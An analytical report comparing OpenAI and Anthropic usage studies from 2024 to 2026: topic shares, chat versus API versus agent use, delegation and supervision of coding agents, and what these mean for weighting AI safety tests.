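For July 2024 to June 2025, OpenAI has published two sets of shares for the same product. Both studies used the same prompts and the same classifying model, yet they disagree most about information:

| Topic | Series | July 2024 | June 2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking information | Chatterji and colleagues | 14% | 24% | +10 |
| Seeking information | Signals | 16.7% | 18.3% | +1.6 |
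| Writing | Chatterji and colleagues | 36% | 24% | −12 |
| Writing | Signals | 34.1% | 25.7% | −8.4 |

Search Engine Journal found no explanation in the October release, but OpenAI had given one in February, in an earlier version of its methodology page. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, Signals samples evenly from all messages, while the 2025 study took one message from each sampled conversation, "resulting in some variations in reported shares".

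The effect can be large. Suppose that 40 people each look up one fact with a single message, and 60 people each send four messages while revising a letter. If we sample one message from each conversation, 40 out of 100 are look-ups, or 40%. If we sample from all messages, 40 out of 280 are look-ups, or 14%. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how often people come to ChatGPT for a fact, and the second measures the share of messages that ask for one. Chatterji and colleagues call their percentages shares of messages, but they are closer to shares of conversations.

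The difference in sampling might explain the whole gap, but only if conversations about information became much shorter compared with others within a year. If each conversation keeps to one topic, the Signals share divided by the paper's share gives the length of that topic's conversations relative to the average. For information, this ratio fell from about 1.2 in July 2024 to 0.76 in June 2025, so these conversations would have gone from a fifth longer than average to a quarter shorter. This is possible, for example if people began to use ChatGPT for quick searches they used to do elsewhere. But OpenAI has not published conversation lengths by topic, so outsiders can't check it.

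Other differences might account for part of the gap. The 2025 study left out people who gave an age under 18 but kept those who gave no age, whereas Signals counts only accounts with a declared age of at least 18. The study also averaged its shares over 28 days, which makes the monthly comparison less exact. Random error is far too small to explain a gap of almost six points. OpenAI adds noise to the Signals figures to protect privacy, but according to the formula in the first edition's documentation, that noise amounts to at most a few dozen messages in a sample of 100,000.

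A figure such as 18.3% is therefore less certain than it looks. Sampling error is about a tenth of a point in the current Signals data, but the choice of what to count moves the result by several points, and the classifier's errors could move it further. In both series, writing lost share and information gained it, but information's share grew by a tenth in one and by more than two thirds in the other. OpenAI also revises earlier months when it publishes a new edition, so a citation of a Signals figure should include the version number.

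The choice of series matters when weighting a safety test by real use. If a model failed on 1% of information questions and on nothing else, its estimated failure rate for June 2025 would be 240 per 100,000 using the 2025 study's share and 183 using the Signals share. Signals is better for estimating failures per message. The 2025 study's series is closer to the chance that a conversation goes wrong, although it also looks at only one message in each conversation.

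### Chat did not turn into coding

Programming remained a minority of consumer ChatGPT use in 2026, even as coding agents grew quickly. The three largest topics made up 69.7% of messages in September 2026. If multimedia stayed near its mid-year 7.8%, technical help, self-expression and unclear or other messages shared the remaining 22% or so. Technical help also includes mathematics and data analysis, so programming must have been well below 22%. The best published estimate of programming's share is the 2025 study's 4.2%, though that figure is an average over a period when the share of technical help was falling.

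Programmers still used ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues matched about 40,000 users to public information about their jobs. Among people in computer-related jobs, 57% of messages were about work, and technical help made up 37% of those work messages. Programming makes up a small share of all messages mainly because people in other jobs send most of them.

The share of practical guidance barely changed, but it became the largest topic because writing's share fell. The volume of both guidance and information questions grew greatly as total use increased. In August 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than a billion users. More people now ask it about their health, studies or purchases, where a wrong answer can hurt them.

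The format of the 2023 safety tests still roughly fits consumer ChatGPT, since most people still type a message and read a reply. But only a small part of the tests covers everyday advice, and HarmBench is the only one of the five early test sets that includes any images.

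## 2025–early 2026: Claude in the chat window and through the API

Programming makes up only a few per cent of messages on consumer ChatGPT, but it is the most common use of Claude. Computer and mathematical tasks, most of them coding, made up 34% to 40% of chat conversations in each sample that Anthropic took for its Economic Index between the winter of 2024–25 and February 2026. From September 2025, the Index also covered API traffic. Coding requests were even more common there than in the chat window, and exchanges with the model rarely went back and forth.

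### Five reports in thirteen months

Anthropic published five editions of the Index between February 2025 and March 2026, with public data from the first onwards. Handa and colleagues wrote the first edition, and Appel and colleagues wrote the third. The fourth and fifth are Anthropic's *Economic primitives* (2026) and *Learning curves* (2026).

| Published | Data from | Surfaces | New in that edition |
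|---|---|---|---|
| February 10, 2025 | December 2024 and January 2025 | Chat | Tasks by occupation, automation and augmentation |
| March 27, 2025 | February and March 2025 | Chat | Update with Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| September 15, 2025 | August 4–11, 2025 | Chat and API | API traffic, countries and US states |
| January 15, 2026 | November 13–20, 2025 | Chat and API | Purpose, difficulty, autonomy and success of each conversation |
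| March 24, 2026 | February 5–12, 2026 | Chat and API | Choice of model, effect of experience |

The editions match conversations to tasks in O*NET, a US government database of what people in each occupation do. The match depends on the request, regardless of who sent it, so a student revising for an exam and a teacher preparing a worksheet both count under education, and a shop owner who asks for a website counts under computing.

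For the September 2025 edition, Appel and colleagues drew a million conversations from the Free and Pro chat plans and a million records from the API. The API records came from customers who accounted for about half of Anthropic's first-party API traffic.

### Swings in the chat window during 2025

Coding's share of chat conversations peaked at 40% in March 2025, then fell to 36% in August and 34% in November. Education's share rose from 9% in January to 12% in August and 15% in November.

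Some uses grew because Anthropic added a feature. After it released web search in March 2025 and a research mode in April, searching electronic sources grew from 0.03% to 0.49% of conversations, and internet research from 0.003% to 0.27%. A test designer working from the January logs would have given both uses little weight.

Within coding, people moved from fixing programs towards writing new ones. Over the eight months to August, tasks that create code rose from 4.1% to 8.6% of conversations, while tasks that fix it fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. Appel and colleagues think models may have become more reliable, so users spend less time fixing code. The task labels are imprecise at this level of detail, though. O*NET has two nearly identical tasks for modifying software to correct errors, and over the same period one rose from 2.5% to 3.8% while the other fell from 4.8% to 2.7%.

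Directive conversations, in which the user hands over a whole task, rose from 27% of the first sample to 39% in August 2025, and automation overtook augmentation for the first time. Appel and colleagues suggested that better models needed fewer corrections, or that users had learned to trust them with more. By November the directive share had fallen to 32%, and augmentation was again more common than automation, at 52% to 45%. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as file creation and a memory that persists between chats, had kept people more involved.

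Each explanation fits only one of the two movements. Anthropic concluded that the August figure had exaggerated a real trend towards automation, but the evidence for that trend is thin. The automated share was 41% in January and 45% in November, and a change of classifier alone can produce a four-point difference. However, Appel and colleagues found that directive use rose across a wide range of occupations, which makes it less likely that labelling error alone explains the rise up to August.

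### What software asked for in August 2025

The September 2025 edition was the first to compare the two surfaces. These are the shares for five large occupational groups:

| Tasks typical of | Chat | API |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical jobs | 36% | 44% |
| Office and administrative support | 8% | 10% |
| Life, physical and social science | 7% | 7% |
| Arts, design, entertainment and media | 8% | 5% |
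| Education and libraries | 12% | 4% |

The 15 largest groups of API requests covered about half the traffic, and most of them concerned software. Fixing technical problems in programs and debugging the visible part of web applications each accounted for about 6% of requests, and building and testing AI systems accounted for about 5%. The groups outside programming included marketing, business and journalistic writing, at 4.7% of requests, and processing business and recruitment data, at 1.9%.

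The eight-point gap in coding is modest. Appel and colleagues conclude that, for many kinds of work, what the model can do matters more than which product people use to reach it. Chat and the API differed much more in how the user and the model divided the work. Automation made up 77% of API records and augmentation 12%, while chat was split almost evenly between the two. Automation was the more common pattern for about 97% of O*NET tasks in the API, compared with 47% in chat. The 97% may be somewhat too high, because the researchers counted a pattern as zero whenever privacy rules hid its share, which makes rare tasks look more one-sided than they are.

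Appel and colleagues cite a US Census Bureau survey in which 9.7% of firms reported using AI to produce goods or services in early August 2025, up from 3.7% in autumn 2023. In the information sector, which includes software publishers, one in four did. This fits an API dominated by software work, but the survey question doesn't cover what firms use AI for, so it can't confirm the 44%.

### Why requests from software look different

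A recruiter might paste a CV into the chat window and ask for a summary. She reads the result, asks for a shorter version, and then asks whether the candidate speaks German. If her firm automates the job, a developer writes the instruction once, and a program sends it to the model with each new CV and stores the summary in a database. Nobody follows up on the response, so this is a directive exchange under the Index's definitions. A wrong summary may go unnoticed until someone makes a decision based on it.

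The program also supplies the context that the recruiter would have typed or explained. An API request can include standing instructions, files and whole datasets. Customers pay for every token they send, so they have a reason to include only what the task needs. Appel and colleagues found that tasks with 1% longer inputs tended to have 0.38% longer outputs, which means that doubling the input goes with about 30% more output. They infer that a lack of accessible information may hold back complex uses more than the model's abilities do.

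This may be part of why coding is so common in the API. A software project keeps its files in one repository, where a program can fetch them, while a sales strategy for an important client depends partly on what the account managers know and have never written down.

Automated requests can also be nearly identical. The recruitment program might send the same instruction with 10,000 different CVs overnight, each recorded as a separate request. One developer's decision can therefore change the mix of API use as much as thousands of people changing their habits in the chat window. If the instruction has a flaw, the model may repeat the same mistake in every summary.

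Part of the gap between 77% and 50% may come from what each sample counts as a record. The chat sample counts whole conversations, while the API sample counts single requests with their responses, some taken from the middle of a longer session. A single exchange shows less back-and-forth than a full conversation. The gap is probably too large for this to explain all of it, but the published shares are not enough to correct for it.

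Price seems to have had little influence on the mix. Computing tasks cost over 50% more than sales tasks, yet customers ran them far more often. Among otherwise similar tasks, those that cost 1% more were used 0.29% less, an estimate that Appel and colleagues call preliminary. If they are right that customers care more about what a model can do than about price, a better model is likely to change the mix more than a price cut.

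The safety tests of 2023 do not resemble this kind of request. Each question in Do-Not-Answer stands alone, as if a person had typed it. Testing the recruitment program would involve requests that each look harmless. A tester would need the program's standing instruction and a varied set of CVs, and would have to look for errors such as marking down candidates with foreign names.

### New users and school holidays

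Use of the chat window changed again between November 2025 and February 2026, mostly because different people were using it. The table compares the last two samples with the earlier ones. The February figure for augmentation comes from PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening*, an advertising trade press article about the March 2026 edition.

| | January 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 | February 2026 |
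|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat: computer and mathematical tasks | 37% | 36% | 34% | 35% |
| Chat: augmentation | 56% | 47% | 52% | 53% |
| Chat: ten most common tasks | 21% | 23% | 24% | 19% |
| API: computer and mathematical tasks | no sample | 44% | 46% | about 50% |
| API: ten most common tasks | no sample | 28% | 32% | 33% |

Personal use rose from 35% to 42% of chat conversations, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. The remainder, which is mostly work, stayed at about 46%, so personal use grew at the expense of coursework, not work.

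School holidays explain part of the fall in coursework, which dropped by 12 points in countries where most students were on a break and by 5 points where school was in session. New users probably account for much of the rest. The sampling week overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many first-time users, and sign-ups were already rising. Personal use made up 44% of conversations among the newest users and 38% among those who had joined a year earlier. Newcomers more often asked for haikus, sports scores and party food, while longer-standing users more often asked about AI research, revising manuscripts and raising money for a start-up.

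Experienced users also delegated less. According to PPC Land, those who had signed up at least six months earlier were 8.7 points less likely to have a directive conversation, and more likely to refine a draft with the model. This is evidence against Anthropic's suggestion the year before that automated use might be typical of experienced users.

Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison leaves out people who tried Claude a year earlier and gave up, and that early adopters may always have used it differently. A change in who uses Claude can therefore look the same in these data as a change in how people use it. For ChatGPT, Chatterji and colleagues found that the rise in personal messages came mainly from existing users, whereas Anthropic's figures suggest that newcomers played a larger part in Claude's increase.

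People used the chat window for a wider range of tasks. Anthropic had counted more than 3,000 different work tasks in the November sample, and by February the ten most common covered less than a fifth of conversations. A test that copied only those ten would miss the rest. But nearly all the tasks in the February sample had appeared in an earlier one, so people were spreading their use over existing tasks more than finding new ones.

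A popular measure of how broadly people use Claude across jobs also needs careful reading. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026), a review of coding agents, compares Anthropic's figures for the share of jobs in which people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks, which were 36% in January 2025 and 49% by February 2026. Anthropic describes the 49% as cumulative, so it pools tasks from successive samples and cannot fall when people stop using Claude for a task. It barely changed between November and February.

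### Coding moves from the chat window to the API

In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic reported that since August 2025 the share of computer and mathematical tasks had risen by 14% in the API and fallen by 18% in the chat window. These are relative changes, so the table's 50% for the API is August's 44% increased by 14%.

The second seems to conflict with the headline figures, which show the chat share almost unchanged. An 18% fall from 36% would leave about 30%, but Anthropic puts the February share at 35%. The likely reason is that the 35% uses the 2019 edition of the occupational codes, while earlier reports used the 2010 edition, as Anthropic notes in a footnote. If 35% is what remained after an 18% fall, the August share under the new codes would have been about 43%. Coding's share of chat use fell substantially on either set of codes, but the fall doesn't show in the 36%, 34% and 35%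 given in the three reports.

Anthropic describes the change as coding tasks "migrating" to the API, where Claude Code had grown to a large share of the sampled traffic. This is plausible, since a programmer with an agent in the repository has less reason to paste code into a chat, but the shares alone can't prove it. Coding's share of chat would also fall if many new users came to ask about sports scores, even if every programmer stayed. Distinguishing the two explanations would require following individual accounts across chat and the API.

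Claude Code also splits a job into many small requests, and the classifier labels each request as a separate task, so one job can produce many records in the API sample. Suppose the repair of the payment tests from the first section takes 30 requests, and on the same day a travel site sends 30 requests to summarise 30 hotels. Coding makes up half of the 60 records but only one of the 31 jobs. A growing coding share in the API therefore reflects longer sessions as well as more of them. The splitting also explains why the ten most common tasks took up nearly the same share of API traffic in February as in November, since the additional coding was spread over many narrow labels.

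Outside coding, the growth was in routine office work and in processes that run with little human involvement. Office and administrative tasks, such as sorting email and processing documents, rose by three percentage points to 13% of API traffic in November. In the three months to February, the shares of sales outreach workflows, including researching potential customers and drafting cold emails, and trading workflows, including monitoring markets and proposing investments, each at least doubled.

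Different models also receive different work. In February, people with paid chat accounts used Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model at the time, for 55% of their computing tasks and 45% of their educational ones. The share of requests going to Opus also rose with the hourly wage of the job that a task belongs to, by 2.8 percentage points for every extra $10 in the API and by 1.5 points in chat. A failure rate measured over all of Claude's traffic would therefore not apply to each model, even if every model failed equally often on the same task.

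### The fall in automated API use

In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic reported that the automated share of API traffic had "decreased sharply", even though agents were spreading. The main text doesn't give the size of the fall or a reason for it. In November, Anthropic had still described automation as dominant in the API.

PPC Land attributes the fall in API automation to a change in how workflows are classified. Anthropic doesn't give that explanation in the main text, but its other figures make some labelling effect likely. In August, 77% of API records were automation and 12% augmentation, which left 11% that fitted neither. Anthropic also reports that augmentation in the API rose only slightly, so if automation fell sharply, many more records must now fit neither class. As a hypothetical example, if automation fell to 60% and augmentation rose to 15%, the unclassified share would rise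 from 11% to 25%.

Claude Code could produce this result. In the middle of a repair, one request might contain the output of a failed test, and the response might change one line of a file. The programmer gave the original instruction many steps earlier. A classifier that has to decide whether a person handed over a task, reported an error or refined a draft has little evidence to use, because no person did any of these things at that step. The five patterns apply less often as such fragments make up more of the sample.

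It is also possible that programmers using Claude Code correct it often, which would be a real increase in human involvement. But that should have raised augmentation more than slightly. Elsewhere in the same edition, Anthropic writes that coding is moving to "more automated workflows" in the API, so it evidently doesn't see the fall as a sign that people are supervising more closely.

The 77% figure is from August 2025, before Claude Code made up so much of the sampled traffic, so it isn't a reliable estimate for 2026. Neither that figure nor the later fall measures how much work people delegate to agents. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* made a similar point about the November data, which did not track agents separately. By June 2026, Anthropic considered chat transcripts an incomplete record of how people use AI, and changed its methods.

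### Who and what the samples miss

All these figures describe one company's customers, and Claude attracts programmers. The mix of uses also depends on where Claude is popular. In August 2025, coding made up more than half of use in India, compared with about a third worldwide, so rapid growth in India could raise the worldwide share of coding without anyone changing their habits.

The Index's API figures cover only first-party traffic, so they leave out requests that businesses send to Claude through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex. The chat and API shares also can't be combined into one figure for all of Claude's traffic without knowing how much traffic each carries. This hardly matters for coding in August 2025, since any weighted average would lie between 36% and 44%, but the average for automation could lie anywhere between about 50% and 77%.

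Each sample from August 2025 to February 2026 covers only one week. Each includes one weekend, when personal use is higher, so weekends shouldn't distort comparisons between samples much. Holidays, advertising campaigns and new features can, as the February sample shows. Some chat window traffic may also not come from ordinary users. Appel and colleagues found that a notable part of Utah's unusually high use per person might come from coordinated abuse, with a high share of directive conversations. They checked that this did not drive their results.

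Before drawing the August chat sample, Appel and colleagues deliberately removed conversations that Anthropic's systems had flagged as possible violations of its rules. For safety work, this is the most important omission. They also published a group of similar requests only if it contained at least 500 conversations from at least 250 accounts. In a sample of a million conversations, this threshold excludes any kind of request that occurs less than once in 2,000. Many of the requests that safety tests imitate, such as questions about making weapons, are probably rarer than that.

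## 2026: from conversations to delegated tasks

Anthropic's API samples split an agent's work into single requests, so they couldn't show how much work a person had handed over. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published studies of the agents themselves. A small minority of users had started to delegate whole tasks, but they accounted for a large part of the text the models produced.

### Few accounts, many tokens

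Johnston and colleagues compared three groups of users. Individual users have personal plans (Free, Go, Plus or Pro), organisational users have Business or Enterprise accounts, and the third group works at OpenAI. The table covers the 28 days before June 11, 2026, and includes only people who used ChatGPT or Codex in that time.

| Group | Share who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
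| Individual users | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisational users | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | nearly all | 99.8% |

If exactly 1% of individual users used Codex, the average Codex user got about 20 times as many tokens from it as the average user got from ChatGPT. For organisations, the same calculation gives about ten times. So Codex has a larger share of tokens in organisations because a larger proportion of people there use it, even though each uses it less heavily relative to chat.

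A few heavy users can also make a whole profession look as if it has switched to Codex. Codex generated 88.3% of all the tokens that engineers in organisations received, but only 26.8% of the average engineer's tokens. The second figure gives each engineer equal weight, so engineers who never open Codex lower it. For people in legal jobs, the two figures were 17.6% and 1.9%. Most people in legal jobs with access to Codex had not changed how they used AI, although a few had changed a great deal.

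OpenAI's own staff switched to Codex quickly. Through August 2025, the average employee got less than 10% of their tokens from it, according to *How agents are transforming work* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the study. Engineers switched first. In the legal and recruiting departments, Codex's share was close to zero in January 2026, about 20% in early April, and about 75% within another month.

OpenAI presents this as a preview of work elsewhere, but the conditions were unusual. Employees had no usage limits, many worked on or near the models, and the company ran training sessions during the months when the share rose fastest. Johnston and colleagues accept that OpenAI isn't representative of other organisations today. OpenAI's experience shows that a legal department can move most of its AI use to an agent, but it is weak evidence that other legal departments will do so soon.

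### How OpenAI estimated the length of a task

Johnston and colleagues also estimated how large the delegated tasks were. They gave a small model, GPT-5 mini, the Codex requests from a random 0.1% of individual accounts that had allowed OpenAI to train on their data. The model estimated how many minutes an experienced person would need to do the same work without AI. They told it to count only hands-on work, not time spent waiting for approvals or for a program to build.

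In December 2025, 35.4% of these users made at least one request that the model estimated at an hour or more. In May 2026, 70.2% did. The share with at least one request of eight hours or more rose twelvefold, from 2.1% to 25.6%. The paper's abstract gives "nearly tenfold", probably because it measures from the start of 2026, when the share was already a little higher.

To check the estimates, the researchers ran the same model on 1,000 random problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site that records how quickly people solve each problem. The estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and at 0.69 with the site's difficulty score. They were generally longer than the solvers' times, as expected, because those solvers are some of the fastest competitive programmers in the world.

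These correlations show that the model can tell easy problems from hard ones, though it makes many errors in individual cases. They are much weaker evidence about the eight-hour threshold, because contest problems are self-contained puzzles that people solve in one sitting, unlike a day's work on an unfamiliar repository. OpenAI describes the thresholds as "directional rather than exact".

But a constant error wouldn't create the trend. If the model always gave double the true time, the eight-hour threshold would really be four hours, and the share of users above it would still have risen sharply. An error that changed over time would be a bigger problem. For example, if users learned to write longer and more detailed instructions, the model might rate the same job as larger in May than in December.

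The choice to count people with "at least one" long request matters more. Suppose one request in 100 is a full day's work and this rate never changes. Someone who makes ten requests a month has a 10% chance of making at least one long one, while someone who makes 50 has a 39% chance. The share of users with a long request can therefore rise simply because people use Codex more often. The 25.6% is a share of users, not of requests, and it doesn't measure how many of the long tasks Codex completed.

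Codex users were more than twice as likely in the first turn of a session as in the fourth to ask for work that would take a person over an hour. People seem to hand over the main job at once and then ask for smaller corrections. A tester who samples turns at random would therefore see a smaller share of big jobs than one who samples the first turn of each session.

### Several agents at once

While an agent works for half an hour, its user can start another. Johnston and colleagues counted how many Codex turns each person had running at the same time during the week before June 11, ignoring overlaps of 30 seconds or less. About 64% of individual users and 67% of organisational users never had two running at once, and most of the others ran at most two. At OpenAI, only 10.7% of users never ran more than one at a time, and 28.6% had five or more running at some point.

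The time agents spent working was just as uneven. On June 11, the median OpenAI employee had Codex turns running for a total of 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day, which is possible only with several agents running at once. The totals include pauses of up to 30 minutes between responses, so they overstate the time the model spent generating text.

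Users also increasingly saved their instructions for reuse. Codex calls a saved set of instructions a skill, which can also include programs and reference files. For example, a team might write a skill that describes how its monthly report should look. The share of weekly users who used at least one skill rose from 5.4% on March 1 to 26.6% on June 11, though this includes skills that OpenAI supplies with Codex. When a user relies on a skill, they may type a single line while the model receives pages of instructions, so a test prompt copied from the typed line alone would leave out most of the input.

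### Why Anthropic no longer relies on chat transcripts

Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 Economic Index that most use of Claude a year earlier had been conversation. With the growth of Claude Code and Cowork, sessions increasingly consisted of long-running agent work, and chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people used AI. A conversation often produces only the text on the screen, whereas an agent session may produce a changed program or a finished slide deck even if the person typed very little.

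Anthropic therefore added a classifier that sorts what each session produces into more than 30 categories. It also began to sample a small share of conversations continuously, instead of taking one-week samples as in earlier editions. In chat and Cowork, 93% of conversations produced something the classifier could identify. The most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Code and other technical work made up about a sixth.

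A classifier also rated how many decisions the user left to Claude, on a scale from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Calculations and translations scored low because the request largely determines the answer, while websites, games and presentations scored high because the model has to choose among many acceptable versions. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork conversations, and higher for 26 of the 31 kinds of output that Anthropic compared.

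Anthropic attributes about two thirds of the gap to people delegating more when they do the same task in Claude Code, and the remaining third to a different mix of outputs. Suppose, for illustration, that people make only translations and websites. In chat, translations score 2, websites score 3, and each makes up half of the output, so the average is 2.5. In Claude Code, users delegate slightly more, which raises the scores to 2.2 and 3.2, and websites make up 60% of the output, so the average is 2.8. Of the 0.3-point difference, 0.2 comes from more delegation and 0.1 from the larger share of websites.

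Anthropic's example of the same task with more delegation is the blog post from the first section, which took a median of 13 rounds in chat and one prompt in Claude Code. Anthropic found that the underlying requests were similar in both. In at least half of the Claude Code sessions for this task, the user sent only one prompt.

The example may make the difference in delegation look larger than it is. Someone who writes blog posts with a coding tool may have saved a style guide and an outline in a file, so one prompt conveys what a chat user explains over several rounds. This person still delegates the writing but may have made more of the decisions than the single prompt shows.

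Claude Code sessions also run on stronger models. Opus handled 54% of them, compared with 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. When Anthropic compared only sessions on Sonnet, a less capable class of model, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. That seems right, but the drop from 0.37 to 0.26 points suggests that the choice of model might explain some of the gap. Comparing sessions on the same model also doesn't remove differences between the people who choose each product.

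0.37 points is hard to interpret on its own because the scale has no natural unit. The change from 13 rounds to one prompt is easier to use in designing a test. A tester could give a model the same blog request in both forms and compare the results. This matters because a user who reads 13 drafts has many more chances to catch a false claim than one who reads only the last.

### What people and the agent decide

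Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript and assigned it to one of nine kinds of work. Where possible, the researchers compared these labels with automatic records. For example, the records showed changed code in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code.

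The kinds of work changed a lot in seven months:

| Main purpose of the session | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing broken code | 33% | 19% |
| Operating software, such as deploying or monitoring it | 14% | 21% |
| Writing documents or analysing data | about 10% | about 20% |

Appel and colleagues found a similar move away from fixing programs in the chat window in 2025. The growth in the use of agents to operate software deserves more attention from safety testers, because an agent that deploys a program can affect its users directly, while a bad suggestion in a chat window has no effect until someone acts on it.

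The researchers also used a model to list the decisions in each session and attribute each one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it counts as finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. When the agent repaired the payment tests in the first section, the programmer decided that the tests should pass, and the agent decided which line of code was wrong.

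A typical session had about four turns. Claude took an average of about ten actions per prompt, such as reading a file or running a command, and sometimes more than 100. It wrote about 2,400 words per turn. Claude took about eight actions per prompt when users kept control of execution, and about 16 when it controlled both planning and execution.

People who knew more about the task got more work out of each prompt. Sessions the classifier rated as novice had about five actions and 600 words per prompt, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for experts. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, so an accountant who knows which rules a script must enforce can count as an expert without being able to program.

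Novice sessions also succeeded less often, with 15% reaching "verified success", compared with 28% to 33% of sessions rated intermediate or higher. Verified success requires evidence such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. The researchers compared sessions with similar work, value, month and subject, so the gap is less likely to come from experts choosing easier tasks. The measure still depends on a model's reading of the transcript, and experts may be more likely to run the tests that count as evidence.

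The study covers only interactive sessions, in which a person takes part. It leaves out automated use, such as a company's script that starts Claude Code every night to check for outdated software, which Anthropic says is a substantial share of activity. Johnston and colleagues also excluded turns from automated scripts when they measured running time. Because both studies omit some of the use with the least human involvement, their figures for human control are probably higher than they would be for all agent traffic.

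### How closely people supervise agents

Even in Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Only the longest turns had grown much. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. This figure fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users doubled. Anthropic suggests that the new users, and a return from holiday projects to more tightly defined work, may explain the fall.

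The length of the agent's turns increased smoothly across model releases, so Anthropic concludes that people were giving the agent less freedom than it could already handle. But turn length is an imperfect measure of freedom, because a faster model finishes the same job in less time and a slow test suite can make a simple job take longer.

People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without asking permission for each step in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to beginners approving each step, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

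This pattern is encouraging, but it doesn't show that experienced users catch the mistakes that matter. In Anthropic's sample of interruptions, users stepped in to supply missing technical information or corrections in 32% of cases, and because Claude was slow or doing too much in 17%. People who stay for 750 sessions probably trusted the tool from the start, which may explain part of the difference.

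Anthropic analysed 998,481 tool calls from its API customers. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending an email. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic treats the 73% figure as an upper limit because its classifier sometimes found a person where there was none. Several of the riskiest groups of calls looked like security tests, but Anthropic couldn't always tell these from real work.

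Anthropic also couldn't link separate API requests into sessions, so it couldn't see whether a series of harmless-looking steps led to a harmful result. Its researchers argue that how freely an agent acts depends on the model, the user and the product together, and that pre-release tests can't fully describe it. The same limit applies to any fixed safety test, which can include a simulated user but can't show how real users' habits will change.

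Supervision is harder when agents produce more than people can read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

The six-to-one ratio may overstate how much the agents did. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the same study found agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person. If the six hours include that waiting, agents were active for a little over one hour per employee hour. The waiting also suggests that people, not models, set the pace of the work. The share of interactive sessions spent on setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring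 2026.

### Growth outside software

Software development was the first large use for agents and remains the largest. But the number of Codex users whom OpenAI classifies as non-developers grew 137-fold among individuals and 189-fold in organisations between August 2025 and June 2026. Within OpenAI, the number grew twelvefold.

Multiples this large usually mean the starting number was tiny. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported that Codex had about five million weekly users in mid-2026 and that roughly 20% of them were non-developers, which is about a million people.

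The starting count, for August 2025, may also be too low, which would make the growth look larger than it was. Johnston and colleagues classified users by their requests in the 30 days before June 11, 2026, according to the note on their growth chart. Anyone who tried Codex in August 2025 and later stopped using it would have no recent requests to classify and might not appear in the August count.

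OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, a regular report on its business customers, included similar multiples in August 2026. Weekly Codex users had increased 108-fold since February in legal jobs, 41-fold in both sales and recruiting, and 26-fold in marketing, compared with fivefold in engineering. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology news site, points out that OpenAI gave no absolute numbers for these groups. A 108-fold increase could be from ten lawyers to 1,080, while a fivefold increase could be from 100,000 engineers to 500,000.

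Some of the growth in agent use outside technical jobs is still technical work. In a sample of more than 10 million business messages, coding and running systems or agents made up nearly 75% of messages to agents, while writing was the most common use of ChatGPT. Coding accounted for almost 60% of designers' messages to agents. Designers may now be building working versions of web pages that they used to draw and pass to a programmer.

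Studies differ on whether such a person counts as a developer. Johnston and colleagues classify people by what they most often ask for, so a lawyer who uses Codex mainly to write scripts counts as a developer. In the Claude Code study, Anthropic told its classifier not to treat coding as evidence of a coding job, so the same lawyer counts under legal occupations. The 20% from The Next Web may therefore leave out many people who work outside software.

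Some of the work has little to do with building software. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), a news article on scientific research with Claude, reports that data analysis made up 48.1% of Claude Code sessions and 33.7% of Claude sessions in a sample of 207,049. A researcher may not care about the code itself, and a hidden error in it could end up in a published result.

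### A widening gap between businesses

For businesses as a whole, Codex produced 64% of the output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT in June, according to OpenAI's August report. That is close to Johnston and colleagues' 63.3% for organisational users. *From assistance to execution* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the report, explains that the 64% reflects both how often people use Codex and how much text each task produces.

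The averages also hide large differences between firms. Each month OpenAI ranks its business customers by output tokens per active user and compares the top 10% with firms between the 45th and 55th percentiles. The top firms generated 2.6 times as many tokens per user as these typical firms in January and 8.3 times as many in June. Some gap is certain, because OpenAI picks the top firms each month by the same measure it then compares. The growth of the gap is more informative. Codex probably explains much of that growth, since a few users who run agents all day can raise a firm's average far above that of a firm whose users mostly chat.

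Typical firms increased their token use only modestly over the past year, and OpenAI infers that many organisations still use simple chat assistants. The 64% figure therefore reflects a minority of heavy users much more than the typical firm.

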